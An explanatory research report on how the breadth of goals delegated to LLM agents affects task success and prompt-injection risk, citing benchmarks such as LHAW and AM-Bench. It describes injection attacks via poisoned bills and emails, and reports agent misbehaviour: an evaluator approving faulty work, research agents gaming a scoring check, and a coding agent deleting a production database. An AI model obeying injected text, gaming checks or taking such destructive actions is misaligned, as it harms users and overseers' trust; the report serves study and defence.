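# How the breadth of goals given to LLM agents affects capability and security risk

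## What a delegated goal is and how it can be broad

An LLM agent is a large language model run in a loop. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and stops, an agent takes a task, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again until it judges the task done. A delegated goal is an action or outcome that the agent is to bring about on a person's behalf. Goals differ in breadth, which is how much of the outcome, the actions and their details the agent has to decide for itself. A request for a single bank transfer that gives the amount and account number is narrow, while a request to take care of an inbox is broad.

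Researchers have never agreed on a definition of "agent", but *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) names four characteristics that go with increasing agency. The first is openness of this kind, which it calls underspecification, and the others are directness of impact (acting on the world with no human in between), goal-directedness and long-term planning. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) adopted the same four when they catalogued 67 deployed systems in *The AI Agent Index*. In that list, underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without a concrete account of how. Benchmark designers now mostly use the word for a request that lacks information the agent needs to do what the user intends. A request can be broad without lacking such information. For example, someone who asks for any decent restaurant near the station has left the choice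 open and will be content with any of several answers.

### The loop and the text that enters it

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into six steps. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a prompt from its user. It may fetch documents from a database, and it may reason in writing about what to do next. It then generates a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments, such as a payment function with an amount and a recipient. Ordinary software executes the call. The result joins the text that holds the prompts, and the cycle starts over. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrieval tools, which only fetch information such as a file or a search result, from execution tools, which change something outside the agent, for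 instance by sending an email or running a command.

An agent's principals are the parties whose instructions it should follow. For a commercial agent, these are typically the company that trained the model, the business that built a product on it, and the user. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that covers instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) describes the usual order of precedence as system instructions first, then the user's instructions, then anything in third-party content.

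Third-party content, such as emails, web pages, hotel reviews and tool output, is untrusted because someone other than a principal may have written it. Most of it is harmless, but *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent cannot tell from the text alone whether an adversary wrote it. The paper draws the trust boundary between the agent and the data it reads, and treats the user as honest.

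In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in untrusted content so that an agent will read them during an ordinary task and act on them as if a principal had given them. The attacker never talks to the agent, and the user doesn't know anything is wrong. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces the weakness to how LLM applications assemble their input. Conventional programs have separate channels for different inputs, but LLM applications put the developer's instructions and third-party data into a single stream of natural language. Only textual markers divide the two, and no mechanism reliably preserves the boundary.

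Researchers who test this attack report two main numbers. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. Utility is the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completes, measured both with and without an attack. Neither number means much alone, since an agent that refuses to do anything scores zero on both. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore also combines them as (1 − attack success rate) × utility without attacks, which is high only for an agent that resists hijacking and still completes the user's tasks.

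### Goals, permissions and checks

Breadth is easy to confuse with three properties of the system that receives the goal, none of which depends on what the user asked for: the tools an agent has, the permissions those tools carry, and how often a person checks the work. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the software-security organisation OWASP's list of risks for LLM applications, attributes damaging actions to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy, which roughly correspond to these three properties. In OWASP's account, the developer grants agency by connecting the model to functions and other systems. Those connections are the same whether the user's next message concerns one payment or a month of correspondence.

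Kim and colleagues describe agents along seven dimensions, each running from rigid to flexible: input trust, access sensitivity, workflow, action, memory, tools and user interface. All seven are properties of the system rather than of the goal it is given. Workflow is the closest to goal breadth. At its flexible end, the model chooses its steps as it goes instead of following a sequence that a developer wrote. But a model with that freedom can still receive a request that only one short sequence of steps would satisfy.

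A narrow goal can come with wide permissions. A user may type "send this sum to this account" into an agent that also has access to a mailbox, a document store and a command line. The user has asked for one specific action, but an attacker who gets an instruction in front of the agent can still target everything else the agent can access. A broad goal can also be given to an agent with few permissions. For example, a user may say "Deal with whatever is in my inbox" to an agent that can only read mail and save drafts. The agent will make dozens of judgements, some of them bad, but the drafts will stay unsent until the user sends them.

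In practice, broader goals tend to come with broader tool access. An agent cannot pay the bills it finds in an inbox without a payment tool, and a user who wants the whole job done has a reason to grant one. This makes it harder to tell whether the goal or the access caused a given accident, but a designer can still change either one without changing the other.

How the result is checked is also separate from how broadly the task is specified. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) treats the specification of a task and the control of its result as different dimensions of delegation. For any task, the client can verify the outcome, leave verification to the agent, give it to a third party, or skip it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also lists the granularity of a request and the monitoring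 of the work as separate axes, with monitoring continuous, periodic or triggered by particular events. Breadth does affect how hard the checking is. A reviewer can check an exact transfer by comparing the amount and account number with the request, but for a payment made during the inbox task, the reviewer has to work out why the agent thought a payment was called for.

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, object that developers bury all of these decisions in prompts, tool definitions and runtime policies. They want designers to write down separately what people may delegate to a system, under what authority, with what oversight, and how control returns to people.

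### What a request can leave open

Falcone and Castelfranchi represent a task as an action paired with the state of the world that results from it. They call delegation closed when the client specifies both completely and open when the client specifies them minimally, with degrees in between. In open delegation, the client may name only a result and leave the agent to "bring it about". The agent then has to search for a plan, apply it and sometimes choose between alternatives, so the client has delegated some of the thinking too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about current assistants, arguing that users who make a vague request hand over both the work and considerable authority over how it proceeds.

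A goal can also leave the end state itself open. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) gives the example "write the summary", which doesn't say what to summarise, for whom or at what length. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) changes a task that asked for an exact count of the lines in a file into a request for a suitable summary. Another version of the task names the file but doesn't say what to produce from it.

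A goal can specify the end state and still leave out parameters. "Use the latest dataset" does not identify a dataset, and "send the report to the team" identifies neither the team nor the channel. Constraints are easier to forget because the work can go ahead without them. Huang and colleagues' constraints include permitted actions, approval rules and things the agent must preserve. One of their scheduling tasks omits the ban on access to secret material from the request, but they still score the result against it, so an agent can finish the job and break a rule that nobody told it about.

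Researchers pay less attention to when a delegated goal ends. Huang and colleagues treat completion requirements as part of the goal, which is reasonable for a file or a report but less clear for a standing task such as handling an inbox. That task could cover only the messages there now or every message from today on. Falcone and Castelfranchi discuss a related form, "if it is the case, then do x", where the agent must decide for itself when to act.

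Users almost never specify in an ordinary request who may change any of this later. Researchers have supplied default rules. In *PROVISO* (2026), external observations may supply values but cannot change the objective, and in *On Task, Off Track*, an injected instruction neither redefines the user's request nor authorises further actions. Weng and colleagues derive a set of invariants from the user's prompt at the start, so that text read later can fill in missing details without altering the type or scope of the task. These rules are sensible when the request has a definite objective, but they are much harder to apply when the user has left the agent to find the objective in the mail.

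Some gaps in a goal's wording are harmless. Pu and colleagues separate ambiguity, where a request has several valid readings and each leads to a complete answer, from underspecification, where the agent cannot succeed without the missing information. They test the difference by removing information from a task and running agents on what remains. They call the omission critical if every run fails, divergent if the outcomes vary, and benign if the agent reliably infers what was missing. They discard cases where the cut leaves a different but valid task. For example, shortening "find all users between 18 and 34" to "find all users" widens the goal without making it unclear. An agent that follows the shorter request exactly will return the wrong list to a user who had the age range in mind, and nothing in the wording would give it a reason to ask.

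Information that defines a goal can also come from outside the user's request. Huang and colleagues allow for it to appear in the request, in execution guidance or in tool descriptions. A spending limit in an operator's system prompt therefore narrows a goal that looks unrestricted in the user's message.

### Three grades of specification

Ma and colleagues divide requests by how much of the agent's behaviour they leave to outside content, which is the useful distinction for security. A fully specified request gives the action and all its details, such as a change of postal address with the new address written out. This category also includes read-only questions whose answer is determined by the prompt. In a parameter-open request, the user names the action, but the agent must read one or more details, such as an amount or a recipient, from outside content. In an action-open request, the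 user leaves the choice of action to the content, as with an instruction to do everything on a to-do list at some web address.

Weng and colleagues define the difference formally by writing the agent's next action as *a* = π(*q*, *C*), where π is the agent's way of choosing, *q* is the user's request and *C* is the text the agent has read so far. For a fully specified request, *q* alone determines the correct action. For a parameter-open request, *q* determines the kind of action and *C* determines its arguments. For an action-open request, *C* determines both. An attacker who can write to *C* can therefore influence more of the action as requests become more open, and measured attack success is highest on action-open tasks.

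The grades are coarse. Ma and colleagues assigned tasks to them by hand, and a single request can combine two grades. For instance, a user might specify one payment and then ask the agent to handle anything else that looks urgent. The scheme also leaves out constraints and stopping points, so a fully specified payment gets the same grade whether it has a strict spending limit or none.

### One errand in three versions

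A payment shows how the decisions move from one party to another as the goal widens.

| Request | The user has decided | The agent decides | Outside text can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Send this sum to this account" (fully specified) | The action, the amount and the recipient | Which payment tool to call, and any checks beforehand | Nothing that the task needs |
| "Pay the bill in this file" (parameter-open) | To make a payment, and which file to consult | Which figure is the amount due, which account is the payee's, whether to pay now or on the due date | The amount, the recipient, the payment reference and the due date |
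| "Deal with whatever is in my inbox" (action-open) | Where to look | Which messages matter, what each calls for, which tools to use, whether to ask first, when the job is finished | Which actions to take at all, with their amounts, recipients, deadlines and conditions |

When the goal specifies an exact transfer, outside text should not influence the payment. The agent may still read such text, for example if it looks through recent transactions first and one has an instruction planted in its description field. But because the goal is narrow, anyone who inspects the resulting payment can compare it with the transfer that was specified.

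An attacker can exploit the bill in two ways. Weng and colleagues describe a poisoned bill with an added note requesting a second transfer of the same amount, presented as a service charge. The user asked to pay one bill, so the extra payment looks out of place, but a filter that only checks whether the user's task calls for the payment tool will let it through. The attacker can also replace the account number without adding an instruction. Kim and colleagues classify this as malicious data injection and list attacker-supplied values for financial parameters among their examples. This case is harder because the agent does exactly what the user asked, using a detail that the user never supplied and may not know.

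An agent handling an inbox may rely on the emails to determine what it does, as well as for details. Wang and colleagues distinguish five ways in which a task can depend on what the agent reads: calling the right tool for the next step, copying a parameter from an earlier result, following one branch of a condition, calculating something such as a minimum, and obeying instructions from a source that the user has authorised. One morning's emails can involve most of these. The agent may have to copy a refund amount, book a second hotel if the first is full, pick the cheapest of three quotes, and send a document that a colleague wants by noon. An attacker can falsify the refund amount, the hotel's availability or one of the quotes, or can email a request just as the colleague did.

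### Why the agent has to read

Even a cautious user can rarely specify everything, as Falcone and Castelfranchi explained in 1999. Clients leave tasks open partly to save effort, but also because some of the knowledge the plan needs is local, recent and out of their reach. In their view, delegation to an autonomous agent always involves some openness. For example, a user who already knew the amount and account number on the bill would have little need for an agent that can read it.

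An agent is useful because it decides what the user left open. Often it can decide only by reading something, and whoever wrote the text can influence those decisions. This can happen without hostile intent, as when a badly laid-out invoice leads an agent to pay last month's balance. Falcone and Castelfranchi also expected that the more an agent can solve problems and choose between alternatives, the more likely it is to deliver something other than what the client had in mind.

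Weng and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the request "do what Alice asked in her email". A common defence against prompt injection is to treat everything the agent reads as data and never as instructions. Designs that fix the plan before the agent reads anything apply this defence strictly. The agent then can't carry out the request, because the instructions it needs are in the email. If the agent does accept instructions from the email, it needs another way to tell what Alice wrote from what someone else added, and to judge how much of what Alice wants the user meant to approve. The request doesn't resolve either question, since the user had probably not read the email.

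## How the breadth of a goal changes what an agent completes

A broad goal can raise or lower how much an agent completes, depending on what the request leaves open. If someone asks for a video game editor without describing its layout, an agent that knows how such editors work may choose a good one. But when someone asks for a report to go to "the team" without saying who that is, the agent is missing a fact that skill at sending reports won't provide. Developers who build software from one-sentence prompts mostly see the benefit of leaving choices to the agent. Researchers who delete information from complete tasks mostly see agents do worse because they lack necessary facts.

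### From one sentence to a tested program

*Harness design for long-running application development*, a March 2026 post by an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, describes a system that builds whole applications from a prompt of one to four sentences. Its harness, the software that manages a model's context and runs its tool calls, divides the work among a planner, a generator and an evaluator, all agents running Anthropic's model Claude.

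The planner expands the prompt into a product specification. One single-sentence test prompt asked for a retro game maker with a level editor, a sprite editor, behaviours for the game's characters and objects, and a playable test mode. The planner's specification listed 16 features, including sound effects, an animation system and shareable links to finished games, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. The engineer had told the planner to be ambitious about scope and to look for places to add AI features, so some of the added scope came from standing instructions that the user of such a system would never see.

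The engineer also told the planner to leave out implementation details. If the planner specified a technical detail and got it wrong, the generator would build on the mistake. The specification therefore describes what to deliver, and the generator works out how to build it.

The generator builds in sprints, one feature at a time. Before it writes any code for a sprint, it proposes what it will build and how to verify the result. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two agents exchange files until they agree on what the engineer calls a sprint contract. The contract turns a loosely described feature into testable behaviour. The contract for the game maker's third sprint contained 27 criteria for the level editor alone.

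After each sprint, the evaluator uses Playwright, a browser automation tool, to click through the running program as a user would. It also checks the database and scores the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score is below the threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets a description of what went wrong. One criterion for the game maker required a tool that fills a rectangular area with tiles when the user drags across it. The evaluator found that the tool placed tiles only where the drag began and ended.

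By this stage the agents have set much of their own standard, since the user never mentioned filling rectangles. This setup needs a strict evaluator, and Claude was at first too lenient. In early runs it found real faults, decided they were minor and approved the work anyway. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt, repeating this several times before the grading looked reasonable. The engineer's view of what counts as finished therefore entered the process through the evaluator's prompt rather than the user's request.

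The wording of such criteria can steer the work in unplanned ways. In an earlier experiment with web page design, the engineer's criteria included a remark that the best designs are "museum quality", and the designs began to converge on one look. The engineer also told the generator to decide after each evaluation whether to refine its design or start again. Asked for a Dutch art museum's website, the generator had produced a polished but conventional landing page by its ninth attempt, but on the tenth it discarded that design and built a three-dimensional gallery with doorways between the rooms. However, the engineer often preferred a design from the middle of a run to later ones.

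### What the extra structure bought

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents*, from November 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed to build a production-quality web application when it ran in a loop with only a high-level prompt, such as a request to clone Anthropic's chat site. The agent tended to attempt the whole application at once. Anthropic responded by having an initialiser agent list the features before any building began. According to ZenML's summary of the post, the list for the chat site had more than 200 features with detailed test steps.

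In the March 2026 comparison, the engineer gave the game-maker prompt to Opus 4.5 working alone and to the full harness. The single agent finished in 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked right when it opened, but the characters in the game did not respond to any input. The harness produced a game the engineer could play, although the character sank into platforms and one level had a wall too high to jump.

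The comparison used one prompt and one run of each system, and the person who designed the harness judged the results. The harness cost about 22 times as much, and the post describes no run of a single agent with a $200 budget. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of planning from that of more time and more testing.

After Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the engineer removed one component of the harness at a time. Without sprints, the generator still worked coherently for over two hours. Without the planner, it started building straight from the prompt and produced a program with fewer features, so the engineer kept the planner. An agent given a broad goal may therefore attempt only a modest version of what the user asked for.

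The planner was also cheap. In a run that built a music production program from a one-line prompt, it took under five minutes and cost $0.46 of the $124.70 total. Three rounds of building cost about $114, and the evaluator accounted for most of the rest. The evaluator was worth its cost because it found broken features. After the first round, it reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline, and after the second, that the record button captured no sound.

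### Choices and facts

The game-maker prompt had no hidden correct answer. The engineer expected to build a level and play it, and many layouts, colour schemes and sets of features would have met that expectation. When a request withholds a fact, the agent has to arrive at the meaning the user had in mind and then carry it out:

P(success) = P(right reading) × P(carrying it out, given the right reading)

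A more capable model raises the second factor, but it raises the first only if it can find or infer the missing fact. When the user has delegated a choice, many readings are right, so the first factor is already close to one. Openness can then raise the second factor too, because the agent can pick an approach it can complete and change course when a test fails. A user who fixed the approach in advance might have chosen a bad one.

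Most real requests leave out both details the user doesn't care about and requirements the user does. A teacher who asks for a game maker may be happy with any set of features but need it to run on the school's old tablets. A planner could write a long, sensible specification without discovering the tablet requirement.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that LLMs met 41.1% of unstated requirements by default. However, prompts that left requirements out were twice as likely to get worse results after a change of model or wording, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. The study looked at prompts for LLM applications in general. An agent with tools can do better when the missing information is in a file it can open.

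Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that coding models that lack a fact about a task often settle on a single wrong reading instead of giving different answers on different tries. A user who reruns the task and gets the same answer therefore learns little about whether the model understood the request. One task asked for the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. The models kept returning the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests required the largest whole number. This kind of consistent error affected about a tenth of the tasks in MBPP, a set of beginner programming problems that researchers generally regard as well specified. The rate rose above half on some deliberately underspecified versions of the same tasks.

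### Deleting facts from tasks that agents can do

LHAW (Pu and colleagues, February 2026) measures how much worse agents do when facts are withheld. It takes tasks that agents can mostly handle and deletes part of the instructions. The tasks come from three benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code, and MCP-Atlas tests whether an agent can pick and call the right tools across many services. A language model sorted the information in each task into goals (what to deliver), constraints (thresholds, filters and methods), inputs (which file or system to use) and context (background knowledge, such as who "the team" is). The researchers then removed one or two pieces at a time. The final set has 285 altered tasks.

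They report pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent completes in at least one of three attempts. This measure is lenient because a user normally wants the first attempt to work. The table shows the MCP-Atlas results as percentages.

| Model | Complete instructions | Information removed | Information removed, agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 |
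| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 |

The scores in the first column are perfect because the researchers kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 could all solve. The fall in scores therefore doesn't reflect a lack of ability. Its size depends partly on the researchers' decision to draw half of these altered tasks from those that agents had failed in every preliminary trial. Omissions in an ordinary user's requests might lower success rates much less.

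The losses were smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where scores fell from 87–96% to 69–79%. Only 31 of its 100 altered tasks were the always-failing kind, and a code repository often contains the information missing from the instructions. On TheAgentCompany, scores fell from 54–69% to around 30%.

Removing a goal, a constraint or an input had similar effects on MCP-Atlas, with pass@3 between 31% and 49% depending on the model. Removing context did far less harm, with scores between 75% and 92%. Those scores are all multiples of one twelfth, though, which suggests that they come from only about a dozen tasks. Opus 4.5 completed 60.5% of the tasks with one piece of information removed and 38.7% of those with two removed.

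### What each kind of gap costs

Huang and colleagues ran a larger test, AM-Bench, in October 2026. It has 48 tasks, each written in full and in six reduced versions, in which the goal, the context or a constraint is ambiguous or missing. They paired five models with four harnesses and ran each pair three times on every version of every task, for 20,160 runs. They scored separately whether the agent completed the intended task and whether it followed the constraints, and counted a run as a success only if the agent did both. The table shows averages over all the agents. Tokens are the units in which models process text.

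| Instructions | Completion (%) | Compliance (%) | Success (%) | Tokens per run (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | 106.9 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 126.7 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 119.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 181.1 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 166.0 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 125.9 |
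| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 138.1 |

Unclear goals lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions. The agents mostly followed the rules but did not produce what the task required. They succeeded 12.5% of the time when the goal was missing and 76.5% of the time when it was stated. If agents that guess the right goal are as reliable as agents that are told it, these rates imply that agents guess a missing goal correctly about one time in six.

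Unclear context lowered completion nearly as much, by about 51 points. It also increased token use the most, by an average of 66,600 tokens per run compared with full instructions, probably because agents were locating possible data sources and comparing them. Missing context did almost no harm in LHAW, but the two studies define context differently. Huang and colleagues include input files and data sources, while Pu and colleagues classify those as inputs, and removing inputs also lowered completion considerably in their test.

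When constraints were unclear, by contrast, completion fell by only 2.1 points, while compliance fell by 73.0. When the constraint was missing altogether, agents finished slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but every finished run broke the rule. Unlike a missing goal or file, a missing rule doesn't get in the way of the work, which would give the agent a chance to notice it, and someone who checks only whether the task was finished would conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

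The benchmark's design makes these losses larger than many users would experience. Huang and colleagues score every version against the original task, so an agent that writes a good summary still fails if the original asked for a line count. In AM-Bench, every detail missing from a request therefore has a correct answer that the agent hasn't been given, whereas the game-maker experiment left nearly all such details for the agent to decide. This difference largely explains why vague requests did so badly in AM-Bench while a single sentence was enough in the game-maker experiment. AM-Bench's test environments also include distractor tools that lead to the wrong goal or source and restricted tools that break the rules, and each run had a five-minute limit.

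Success rates with full instructions poorly predicted those with reduced instructions. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with full instructions but the lowest average rates across the six reduced versions. Success also varied between runs. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had the highest average across the reduced versions, succeeded in at least one of three runs in 39.9% of cases but in all three in only 11.0%.

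### What asking recovers

An agent can ask for information missing from its instructions. LHAW gave agents a tool for sending questions to a simulated user, a language model that has the original instructions and answers only questions about what is missing. This raised pass@3 by 21 to 32 points on MCP-Atlas but by only 4 to 7 points on TheAgentCompany. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains depended on whether the model asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs, and its pass@3 rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above its score on the original tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its runs with no improvement in pass@3, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

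Most models stayed below their original scores even when they could ask a user who knew the answers. Pu and colleagues used a language model to classify the problems with the agents' questioning. The most common was packing several questions into one. Agents also stopped asking too early in 26% of the runs with questions and in 48% of those that failed. GPT-5.2 made large gains, but in 38% of its runs with questions it asked unnecessary ones, which a user who delegated the task to free up time may not welcome.

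Agents can limit their questions to some extent. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 in one condition that the user was sitting with it and waiting to help, and in another that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Over 300 runs, the number of questions fell from 266 in the first condition to 124 in the second, but the agent still made about two thirds of the improvement in its partial-credit score.

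In AM-Bench, nobody answered the agents' questions, and an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted as not having finished. Huang and colleagues therefore estimated what answers would have been worth. They took each run in which an agent asked something and replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the same task with full instructions:

*J*′ = (1 − *C*)*J* + *CF*

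Here *J* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if not, *C* is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if not, and *F* is the success rate with full instructions. The estimate is generous because it assumes that one question gets the user to supply everything they left out.

On this estimate, answers to the agent's questions would raise success by 15.3 points when the goal is unclear, 8.1 when the context is unclear, and about 3 when the constraints are. An agent has little reason to ask about a rule it doesn't know about if nothing is blocking its work, so questions mostly help with tasks that would otherwise go unfinished. Huang and colleagues advise users to state the permitted operations and data access first, then the required result and the inputs.

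Obvious gaps in a goal are easier to repair than subtle ones. Pu and colleagues found that vague wording such as "the file" often led agents to a confident wrong assumption, while deleting the reference altogether could prompt them to ask. The AM-Bench estimates fit this pattern. Agents did worse with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one when they received no answers (12.5% against 25.0%), but better when they received answers (36.6% against 31.6%).

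How often an agent asks for clarification depends on the harness as well as the model. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of the reduced tasks, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Planning may also encourage questions. In Pu and colleagues' comparison of prompting methods using GPT-5.2, agents that wrote an explicit plan asked the most. Each answer is another input that can change what the agent does, so it can affect security as well as success.

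### When more detail does not help

*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing tasks for agents, advises against writing everything down to avoid omissions. It recommends brief instructions that are "as broad as possible and as specific as necessary", and warns that human authors tend to prescribe steps when they should describe the end state. It adds that long requirement documents are usually AI-generated and contain specifics nobody has checked, so a task can be completely specified and still be wrong. This advice comes from practice, and experiments on the question have produced more mixed results.

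Support comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), in which nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. Their score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher and 1 if it matched a model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 after five further days, at a cost of about $18,000.

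Each agent had received a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Progress also suffered badly when the researchers imposed too much structure by requiring the agents to propose ideas, then write a plan, then write code. Agents without a set workflow ran small experiments before committing to large ones. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the workflow tests as preliminary in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report on the project.

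The goal left the method open, but the score defined success exactly. Some agents still found ways around the task. One that was supposed to judge whether code was correct instead ran the code against tests and read off the answer, and the researchers disqualified such entries. Freedom of method helped the agents find methods that scored well on the given problem, but these did not always work elsewhere. One of the agents' best methods gave no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

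Many software projects now include a file, often called AGENTS.md, that tells coding agents how the project is organised and how to work on it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of coding agent and model with and without such files. Files written by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5% on one benchmark and 2% on the other, while files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4%. All of these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The agents followed the files' instructions, so they explored and tested more, which raised costs by over 20% on average.

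This study measured how much extra detail helped when the task was already clear. For the benchmark with developers' files, an LLM first rewrote each task into a precise description, which left little for the files to add. Gloaguen and colleagues still think the files can be useful for telling an agent what it can't find elsewhere in the project, such as an unusual coding convention.

*From Plan to Action* (2026) found a case where prescribed steps do help. The system prompt of SWE-agent, a coding agent, normally includes a standard plan for fixing a software issue. When the researchers removed the plan and told the agent only to satisfy the issue's requirements, performance fell for every model they tried. Most of the issues that agents solved only with the plan were of medium difficulty. Each model also had between 4 and 16 issues that the agent reliably solved only without the plan.

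These results are compatible if detail helps only when it tells the agent something it would not have known or done by itself. A tested procedure for fixing bugs may do that for a model that tends to skip steps. A workflow for open-ended research mostly stops the agent from reacting to what it finds. Models can also handle only a limited number of requirements at once. Yang and colleagues found that stating every requirement did not consistently improve results, because models follow long lists of instructions imperfectly and the requirements can conflict.

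### How far the results carry over to newer models

Findings about planning and structure have become outdated quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it approached the limit of its context window, so Anthropic's engineers built a harness that periodically restarted the agent with a clean context. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, and the engineers dropped the restarts. With Opus 4.6, they no longer needed to split the work into sprints. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* concludes that a harness encodes assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these assumptions stop being true as models improve. A 2025 result showing that agents fail on a one-sentence prompt without a particular kind of scaffolding is therefore weak evidence about an agent in late 2026.

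Human direction may also be becoming less valuable. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which research agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy in small models. Thirty runs started from ideas by experienced human researchers, and in another 30 the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five parallel agents different human ideas did not help either, although different starting points had helped Opus 4.6 a few months before. The newer model may explain the change, but these agents also worked on different problems from the earlier ones and began with a shared survey of the research literature.

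The finding that agents succeed less often when facts are withheld has held up better. LHAW tested models from late 2025, so its exact percentages are probably out of date. Its classification of gaps as critical or harmless also depends on which agents ran the trials, because a newer agent may find a fact in a neighbouring folder that an older one missed. AM-Bench tested newer models, from the GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 families, and still found that success fell sharply when the goal was missing. It did not test the GPT-6 generation. Stronger models will probably search more thoroughly, guess better and ask better questions, but they will still need to get an answer from the user when a fact is not written down anywhere.

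## How agents exceed a goal without any attacker

An agent that lacks a fact may act anyway and do something the user never authorised. This is overreach, and it can happen without an attacker or malicious text. An agent can overreach and still complete the user's task in the same run. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, a company whose software car-rental businesses relied on. A coding agent was reportedly working on the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it deleted the production database and its backups.

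Years before LLM agents existed, writers on AI safety argued for giving machines limited tasks. Today's agents only partly meet the assumptions behind those arguments, but experiments have since found some of the failures the writers expected.

### Goals that more effort cannot improve

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different goals would have reasons to pursue the same means. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* lists self-preservation, desire preservation, self-improvement and resource acquisition among them. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever it is, if it continues to exist, keeps that goal, and gains ability and resources. The argument assumes that the agent has a stable goal that extends into the future and can see how these means would serve it. It is strongest for open-ended goals, because an agent pursuing one can always use more resources.

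An LLM agent meets these assumptions only loosely at best, because its goal is usually a few sentences in its context and most sessions end within hours. But the argument also applies over short periods, when the agent needs very little foresight. For example, an agent that has to upload code and finds its password rejected has a reason to look for another password, whatever the code is for.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer was to limit the goal. His *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) describes an AI that carries out short-term goals set by its users and leaves long-term strategy to them. If they ask it to make all cars pink, it should paint the cars and stop, rather than fill the universe with pink cars. *Task (AI goal)*, a page on the wiki Arbital, which hosted much of this work, calls a goal a task if plans that use more and more effort would not keep satisfying it better.

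"Pay this bill" has a clear end point, because once the bill is paid, there is nothing left to do. "Get our cloud costs as low as possible" has no such point. Whether a goal can be finished is separate from how broad it is. A request to sort out today's inbox is broad because it leaves the agent dozens of decisions, but the agent can finish the work. An instruction to maximise sign-ups by changing only a page's headline is narrow, yet the agent could keep testing headlines forever.

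An agent can also exceed a limited goal if some component of the system still maximizes something. In LLM agents, the harness can introduce such a component. For example, the planner in Anthropic's game-maker experiment had standing instructions to be ambitious about scope, so it could have expanded even a modest request.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons why limited tasks may be safer. The machine needs only enough power for the job, its effects stay within a limited region of space and time, and describing a safe way to do one thing is easier than describing everything people value. It can also ask its user about unclear points before and during the work, but only if it notices them. An LLM agent given a goal in natural language has many chances to miss an unclear point.

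A commenter below the page objects that people cannot make every medium-term decision themselves, because there would soon be too many. The commenter instead proposes an agent that occasionally consults a person and otherwise predicts what the person would have said, and expects its mistakes to be mostly ordinary ones. Someone replies that predicting people's wishes that well may be much harder than building a machine that avoids unnecessary effects and reports large ones in advance. Today's agents are closer to the commenter's design, since they fill most gaps in their instructions by guessing what the user wants. Neither side was mainly concerned with failures such as a lost database, which a company may not consider an ordinary mistake.

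### Choosing a good action instead of the best one

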